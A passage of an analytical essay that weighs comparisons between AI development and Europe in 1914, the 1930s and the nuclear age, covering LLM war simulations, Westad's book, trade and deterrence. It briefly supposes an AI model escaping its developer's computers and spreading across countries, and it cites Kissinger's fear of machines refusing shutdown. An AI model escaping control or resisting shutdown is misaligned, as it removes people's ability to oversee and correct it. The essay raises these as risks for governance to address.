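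Three runs are too few for most comparisons. If the true chance of war with no trigger were one in two, all three runs would still stay peaceful one time in eight. If the trigger made no difference, the gap between the Dardanelles and no trigger would still arise by chance one time in five. Only the contrast between the assassination and no trigger is hard to attribute to chance. Of the ten runs in that comparison, the three peaceful ones were the three without a trigger, which would happen by chance one time in 120.

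The models' prior knowledge of the war is a more serious problem. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples describing a world in which the war never happened, and its simulations still ended in a world war. They took this as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than remembering. But GPT-3.5 was the model that could not play sensibly even before this training, and so few examples could hardly erase what it had learned from a century of writing about 1914. When the researchers restored the real names and told the models to follow history, all three reproduced the historical alliances almost perfectly. The disguised runs varied more, so the models were not copying everything, but a murdered heir, a resentful France and a rising Germany are recognisable under other names.

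The wording of the instructions affected the outcome more than any change the researchers made to the countries. Models encouraged to act aggressively declared war in the first round, while none of those advised to be cautious declared war in ten rounds. Cutting Germany's army to a third of its size, or tripling France's, made no clear difference, although the real general staffs obsessed over the balance of forces. The set-up also had a large effect on the results in Payne's invented crises.

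The scoring also involved choices. The list of correct war declarations was supposed to cover events up to 4 August, but it left out Britain's war with Germany. GPT-4 had those two countries fight in only one of its seven runs and lost no marks for the other six.

Games with human players have the same weakness. *Teaching critical understandings of realism through historical war simulations* criticises classroom exercises that make security the top priority and give students mostly military moves. Students then find that states behave as realism predicts, because the rules allow few alternatives.

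Neither the students nor the models tested Gavin's idea. In WarAgent a country could not call a conference or demobilise, and one model played the whole government, so no general could hide a plan from a chancellor. A useful experiment would use an unfamiliar setting and separate players for ministers and soldiers. Researchers would run it many times, and in half the runs a rule would require the powers to meet before anyone mobilised. Comparing the two sets of runs would give some evidence about institutions even if the players never behaved much like Bethmann or Grey.

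### A forum for a danger that rivals share

The comparison between 1912–13 and 1914 is therefore better evidence than either simulation. It supports having a forum that already exists when a crisis starts, includes the rivals, and must meet before anyone takes a step that is hard to reverse.

Suppose an AI model escapes from an American company's computers and spreads through networks in several countries, including China. Neither government wants this, but each may suspect the other of an attack. If their technical staff are required to meet within hours and can exchange records of what the model did, they have a fair chance of showing it was an accident. If they first have to agree on whether to meet, as Grey's ambassadors did, one side may retaliate before they finish. Each delegation would also need someone with authority over both the diplomats and the people running the computers. In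 Germany in 1914, only the Kaiser had authority over both the diplomats and the army.

The forum also has to produce results. Austria-Hungary gave up on conferences partly because Serbia had ignored the decision of an earlier one until Vienna threatened Serbia. China waited a year for an answer to its complaint about Manchuria. A government that waits that long after reporting a dangerous training run will probably turn to sabotage or start its own project.

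Such a forum would do little to restrain a government or company that wants what the dangerous project may bring, such as lasting military superiority, and is willing to put everyone at risk to get it. Such a member could keep attending to gain time, or walk out, as Germany did in 1933. The other members would at least know it had left, and they could agree beforehand on a response, such as cutting off its supply of advanced chips. The League's members had made no such plan for Germany.

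## The dispute over comparing AI development with 1914 and 1939

A forum that must meet in an AI emergency would fix one weakness that Europe had in 1914. Several writers make the much broader claim that the world today resembles Europe before the First World War. The transfer test examines one arrangement at a time, but a comparison of whole situations implies that enough dangerous arrangements have recurred together to make a similar catastrophe likely. A single important difference can therefore refute it.

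### Kissinger on the United States, China and AI

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, made the comparison in an interview that *The Economist* published in May 2023. *Henry Kissinger says the U.S. and China...* (Bove, 2023) reports that he thought neither the United States nor China had much room for political concessions, and that any disturbance of the balance between them could be catastrophic. He also thought each had convinced itself that the other was a strategic danger.

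Kissinger said that a military confrontation between two such powers had historically been inevitable, but that this was "not a normal circumstance" because of mutually assured destruction and AI. He therefore used AI as a reason why the pattern might break. A war fought with it could be too destructive to risk, as with nuclear weapons. He also feared that machines might one day refuse to be shut off, which has no counterpart in 1914. Earlier that month he had called AI a "totally new problem", as Bove (2023) reported in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.*

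His claim about inevitability is too strong. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, and Europe's great powers settled four serious crises in the decade before 1914.

Kissinger had used 1914 to describe the rivalry, but by October he was relying more on the Cold War to suggest what to do about it. He and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who studies rivalries between rising and ruling powers, asked whether AI could erode the nuclear deterrents that help to keep the peace (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). *The Path to AI Arms Control* describes how American and Soviet leaders learned to limit themselves and persuaded each other to avoid confrontations. It warns that AI differs from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembles them, but still recommends adapting the lessons of the nuclear age.

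### Westad's case for 1914

Odd Arne Westad, a historian at Yale, makes the fullest recent case for the 1914 comparison in *The Coming Storm* (2026). In the Stimson Center's *Arne Westad* (2026), he said he wrote the book because people who compare the present to the Cold War irritated him. He argues that several powers now compete within one capitalist economy, as they did before 1914, whereas two superpowers led rival economic systems during the Cold War. The rest of his argument has five main premises.

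1. The leading power is turning against the global economy it built, because it thinks that others now gain more. This was Britain then and is the United States now.
2. A rising power wants to lead its own region, and the established powers have not worked out what role to give it. Westad compares China with Imperial Germany and stresses that he does not mean Nazi Germany.
3. The rising power has tied itself to a declining neighbour, as Germany did to Austria-Hungary and China has to Russia.
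4. Local conflicts could merge into a larger one. Westad worries most about Taiwan, the Korean peninsula, the South China Sea and the border between China and India.
5. Some influential people think that war could solve their problems, or that it had better come soon if it has to come.

Arne Westad concludes that leaders might be unable to pull back if a crisis on the scale of Sarajevo arrived without warning. In *Arne Westad on 'The Coming Storm'* (Feinberg, Westad and Patja, 2026), he said that great-power tensions were in many ways higher than in the spring of 1914.

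The first three premises cannot explain why war came when it did, because they were already true of Europe in 1910. The last premise matters most, and the evidence for it is good for 1914 but weaker for today. Westad reports that many people in Beijing now believe their neighbour India will grow much stronger over the next generation, as Germans once believed about Russia. He knows China well, but worrying about a neighbour's growth is very different from planning to attack it.

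James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations interviewed Westad in November 2026 and concluded in *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914* that the world looks troublingly like the years before 1914, that wars can begin without leaders necessarily choosing them, and that governments should end small conflicts before they spread. For the second conclusion, he cites the belief of some people in 1914 that war would be better now than later. That evidence supports this conclusion poorly, because a leader who acts on such a belief has chosen war.

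Lindsay also asked why Westad had not picked 1939. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, Westad answered that the hatreds of the 1930s came out of a war that had just destroyed Europe and were made worse by the Great Depression. The world has not recently been through either, though he sees some resemblance in ideology. This is a good reason to doubt that today's societies are like those of the 1930s. But one government could still want a war whatever the others offer, which was the decisive fact in 1939 and depended heavily on Hitler.

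AI has only a small part in this. New Books Network's *Odd Arne Westad, "The Coming Storm"* lists it with nuclear technology, space exploration and trade as fields in which the great powers compete. Domino Theory's review notes that the book never mentions TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Lindsay adds a sentence of his own about AI putting some decisions beyond human reach, but does not develop it.

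The book's argument about speed is probably its most useful part for AI. According to the Lowy Institute's *In the mirror of the future*, Westad thinks rapid change before 1914 made leaders value quick decisions and left their populations fearful and resentful. He advises rising powers to let change happen slowly, for their own good. Proposals to slow AI development rest on a similar idea, but Westad's evidence is about armies and empires.

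### Who plays which part

Westad's readers and interviewers have proposed several other casts for the same drama.

| Part in 1914 | Westad's choice | Another suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | United States | |
| Germany | China | The United States, for its impulsive foreign policy (Feinberg) |
| Austria-Hungary | Russia | |
| France | India | Europe (Milanovic) |
| The place where war starts | Taiwan | Ukraine (Milanovic) |
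| United States | | China, as a distant rising power that trades with the leader (the Stimson Center's Peter Slezkine) |

The last suggestion would be much more hopeful than Westad's, because Britain and the United States never fought over America's rise. Westad replied that the United States was an ocean away from Europe's quarrels, while today's most likely flashpoints are close to China.

The Spectator Australia's *Learning from history requires sophistication and skill* (2026) objects that China, unlike Germany, is not surrounded by rivals in the middle of a fragmented continent. Most of the countries that Westad thinks hem China in (Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Vietnam, Indonesia and India) lie across the sea or behind the Himalayas. So Chinese generals do not face Moltke's problem of having to defeat one neighbour before another finishes mobilising.

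Russia is also a poor match for Austria-Hungary. In a review of *The Coming Storm*, Lawson points out that the Russian army is still strong enough that China is under no pressure to rescue Russia, and that the war in Ukraine has not drawn in other powers. Slezkine made a similar point about Iran and about India and Pakistan. Westad answered that the Balkan Wars had also seemed regional until 1914. That precedent shows that containment can fail after succeeding several times, but it does not show that containment is about to fail now.

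People who accept the comparison can still disagree about what to do. Milanovic (2026), in *Lions of today, sheep of tomorrow*, notes that Westad supports America's "strategic ambiguity" over Taiwan, the policy of not saying whether it would fight for the island, yet blames Britain for being ambiguous in 1914. Westad could answer that a government should be vague in peacetime and clear in a crisis, but Milanovic doubts there would be time to switch. He estimates that Britain had 48 hours at most and that the United States might have one hour in a crisis over Taiwan.

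The Lowy Institute's reviewer defends Westad's *The Coming Storm* as a set of parallels rather than a rigorous comparison. This is fair, since Westad often says that no two situations are the same. But loose parallels cannot support a forecast, and the title will lead readers to find one in the book.

### Neiberg on confirmation bias

Eight years earlier, Michael Neiberg, a historian at the US Army War College, had described the general problem in *Rethinking the "Lessons" of the First World War* (2018). He called history "a good friend of confirmation bias" because people search it for support for what they already believe. He criticised two popular lessons of 1914: that an unusually incompetent generation of "sleepwalkers" was to blame, and that war is likely or even inevitable because the present looks like 1914.

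Allison's book about what happens when a rising power confronts a declining one recommended that the two sides look for agreement where they can. Michael Feinberg, who used to work on China for the American government and interviewed Westad for the website Lawfare, recalled that officials read the book and concluded that war with China was inevitable and they should prepare for it.

People can easily find support in the two world wars for an AI policy they already favour. Those who want AI companies to slow down will notice the general staffs rushing to mobilise in 1914, while those who want the United States to build the most powerful systems first will notice that democracies had armed too late by 1939. Neither group has learned much from the history if they would have recommended the same policy without it.

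Neiberg also described how peaceful June 1914 seemed. France and Germany had resumed normal relations after the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and British and German sailors were getting drunk together at a naval festival in Kiel when the archduke died. This weakens Westad's case, because today's high tension does not resemble the fairly calm month that preceded a general war. The calm was partly superficial, though, since Conrad and Moltke were already pressing for war in private.

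Neiberg himself concludes that leaders should keep re-examining their assumptions, because the strategists of 1914 had planned for a different kind of crisis from the one they faced. This lesson is hard to misuse, but too general to settle any particular dispute about AI.

### Whether trade failed to keep the peace

Westad's worry about collapsing globalisation raises an older dispute over whether trade prevents war. Trade between Europe's great powers grew enormously in the four decades before 1914, but they still went to war. Political scientists have usually concluded that economic interdependence, in which countries rely on one another's trade and money, failed to keep the peace.

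Gartzke and Lupu (2011), in *Economic Interdependence and the First World War*, reject this reading. They find that from 1871 to 1913 the closely connected western powers generally settled their crises without fighting, while crises among the less connected states of eastern Europe regularly turned violent. The war of 1914 also began between two of the less connected countries, Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

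They think the First World War spread through the alliances. Each crisis made Germany and Russia more anxious to show that they would stand by their weaker partners. As those commitments hardened, the countries with the most trade to lose let countries with less to lose decide whether to go to war. In this account, trade discouraged war between countries that traded heavily with each other, but their alliances drew them in anyway.

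Their comparison is useful, but trade was not the only difference between the two halves of Europe. The western powers were quarrelling mainly about colonies, whereas Serbia and Austria-Hungary were quarrelling about territory and survival. Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports in 1913, yet the two countries went to war the next year. Germany was not forced to follow Austria-Hungary either, since Wilhelm and Bethmann chose to write the blank cheque.

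Gartzke and Lupu list the scholars who disagree with them. James Morrow argued that trade that makes one country less willing to fight may make that country's opponent bolder. He also thought that companies trade less with countries they expect to become enemies, in which case peace causes trade more than the reverse. Katherine Barbieri found that between 1870 and 1938 closer trade was associated with more conflict.

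If Gartzke and Lupu are right, the slogan that trade did not save Europe in 1914 is less persuasive, but there is more reason to worry about the present, because cutting ties that restrain governments is dangerous. Chinese and American technology companies both depend on factories in Taiwan, so both countries would suffer if a war closed those factories. American export controls, which keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, may slow Chinese AI, but they also reduce what China would lose in such a war.

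### How a danger from AI would differ from the July Crisis

Even if Westad is right about the great powers, AI might cause a disaster in ways that have little to do with 1914. One reason is that private companies make many of the decisions about AI, whereas bankers and industrialists had no say in July 1914. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few companies now decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, though states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves.

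Rivalry between companies in one country is easier to manage than the rivalry of 1914. Germany and Russia had no government above them, but the American government can inspect its companies or forbid some of their activities. However, it needs the companies' expertise to know what to forbid. Bethmann similarly left military questions to Moltke in 1914. The general staffs are therefore a better comparison for how AI companies deal with their own government than for how they deal with one another.

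Harm may also come from an AI system that no government meant to use. In 1914 armies moved because someone with authority ordered them to, and a threat or a concession could in principle have changed his mind. A model that escapes from its developer's computers may not respond to either, and by then it is too late to threaten the developer. Preventing such an accident takes testing and containment more than diplomacy. The history is relevant earlier, when managers who know roughly how large the risk is decide whether to train the model at all.

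The danger from AI could also build without a declared crisis. In 1914, Austria-Hungary's ultimatum gave every cabinet in Europe a deadline and a reason to meet. AI development may not produce a comparable event, since each model may be only somewhat more capable than the last. In this respect the 1930s are a closer match. Each of Germany's early steps looked tolerable on its own, and the British government did not decide to resist until Britain had lost much of its position in central Europe. The comparison is limited because Hitler wanted a larger Germany, whereas AI developers could build a dangerous system that none of them wanted.

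Chesterman thinks major change in international institutions needs a crisis. The League of Nations was founded after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. There are exceptions, such as the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. But climate change shows how hard it is to act on a slow danger even when scientists broadly agree about it, and they do not broadly agree about AI. If he is right, the harder problem is getting governments to act before an emergency, and advice drawn from July 1914 about staying calm during one does not address it.

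Westad's reviewers emphasize nuclear weapons more than any other difference. Lawson finds it striking that Westad imagines wars over Taiwan and the Himalayas without discussing how these weapons would affect them. In the earlier calculation about shifts in power, a state did better by fighting now only if its chance of winning was going to fall by more than the combined costs of war. If a nuclear war would cost each side at least half the value of what is in dispute, those costs add up to at least 1. A state's chance of winning cannot fall by more than 1, so it would never do better by fighting now.

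AI could change those numbers, as Kissinger and Allison feared. If a country's AI could find and disable nearly all of a rival's missiles, but the rival would catch up within two years, the leading country's chance of winning might be 0.95 now and 0.3 later, and its losses from attacking now might be only 0.1. If the rival would still lose 0.5 in a later war, the 0.65 fall in the leading country's chance of winning exceeds the combined losses of 0.6, and it does better by attacking now. But if a handful of missiles survived, its losses would rise again and the attack would be a terrible mistake, so the country would have to trust its AI completely.

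For now, nuclear deterrence is a strong reason to expect more caution than in 1914. But Lawson cites Robert Jervis's repeated warning that policymakers still treat nuclear weapons as more powerful conventional explosives. Leaders who think that way will be less careful than the logic of deterrence implies.

Software is also harder to count than armies and railways, as Gavin found with cyber weapons. Inspectors can count chips and data centres, which would be a good start, but two countries with the same number of chips may train very different models.

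Better information about a rival does not always reassure a government, however. Germany had a fairly accurate idea of Russia's plan to enlarge its army, and that knowledge frightened Moltke. AI inspections would reassure a government only if they showed that its rival was keeping to a limit. Without a limit, they might only show how fast the rival was advancing.

### The nuclear age as a rival precedent

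Writers on AI governance draw comparisons with nuclear weapons more often than with 1914. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and sorted them into four groups, covering the early years of a new technology, international security, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. Many proposals, such as an inspection agency for AI or a national effort like the Manhattan Project, copy a nuclear institution directly.

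The period before the first bomb has no good parallel in 1914. From 1938, when scientists discovered nuclear fission, some physicists understood that a bomb was possible and argued about what to do. Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their results secret. Hatz describes a study by Katja Grace, which found that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success. Researchers who warn about AI systems that do not exist yet are in much the same position.

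Between 1944 and 1951, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, as cited in Hatz's review, influential people seriously considered proposals like the Baruch Plan that would normally have seemed naive. The plans failed, but the attention they received suggests that a shock can briefly make radical agreements possible, so it helps to have a workable plan ready beforehand.

Jeffrey Ding studied a later case, American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to work together and trust each other, because each risked exposing secrets. AI developers would face the same problem if their best safety methods revealed how their models worked.

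Critics answer that AI is too different for any of this to transfer. According to a chart by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI is a general-purpose technology, is led by the private sector, is often openly available, and has not yet caused mass deaths. Hatz accepts most such differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it gives researchers concepts like deterrence, helps them avoid policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Researchers also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

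She is right that an imperfect comparison can teach something, but almost any comparison meets this standard if its failures also count as lessons. A precedent also makes bad radical ideas respectable as easily as good ones. A proposal to control AI chips as governments control uranium still needs evidence that chips are scarce and traceable enough to control.

Set side by side, each precedent fits some features of AI that the other misses.

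| Feature of AI today | Europe in 1914 | Nuclear weapons after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has seen the worst outcome | Fits: no leader had experienced an industrial war between great powers | Does not fit: everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima |
| Several powers and their allies are involved | Fits | Fits less well, since two superpowers dominated |
| The technology needs scarce physical ingredients | Does not fit | Fits: uranium and plutonium then, advanced chips now |
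| Rivals would have to inspect each other | Little to learn from | Decades of experience |
| Private companies lead development | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The nuclear age is therefore the better source on what an agreement should contain and how to check it. The crisis of 1914 is more useful for understanding how a crisis can escalate before any agreement exists, particularly when allies misjudge each other and officials hide their plans. It is also more useful for understanding why people disbelieve warnings. American and Soviet leaders had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the governments of 1914, like people who argue about AI now, had only predictions.

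Neither precedent is much help in governing private companies, or a dangerous thing that anyone can copy in minutes. RAND compared AI with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as well as nuclear technology, and asked how governing physical assets differs from governing non-physical ones. Encryption may be the closest match on that point, because governments can lock up uranium but have no practical way to get back every copy of a program once it is public. The same is true of an AI model that has been published by its developer or stolen.
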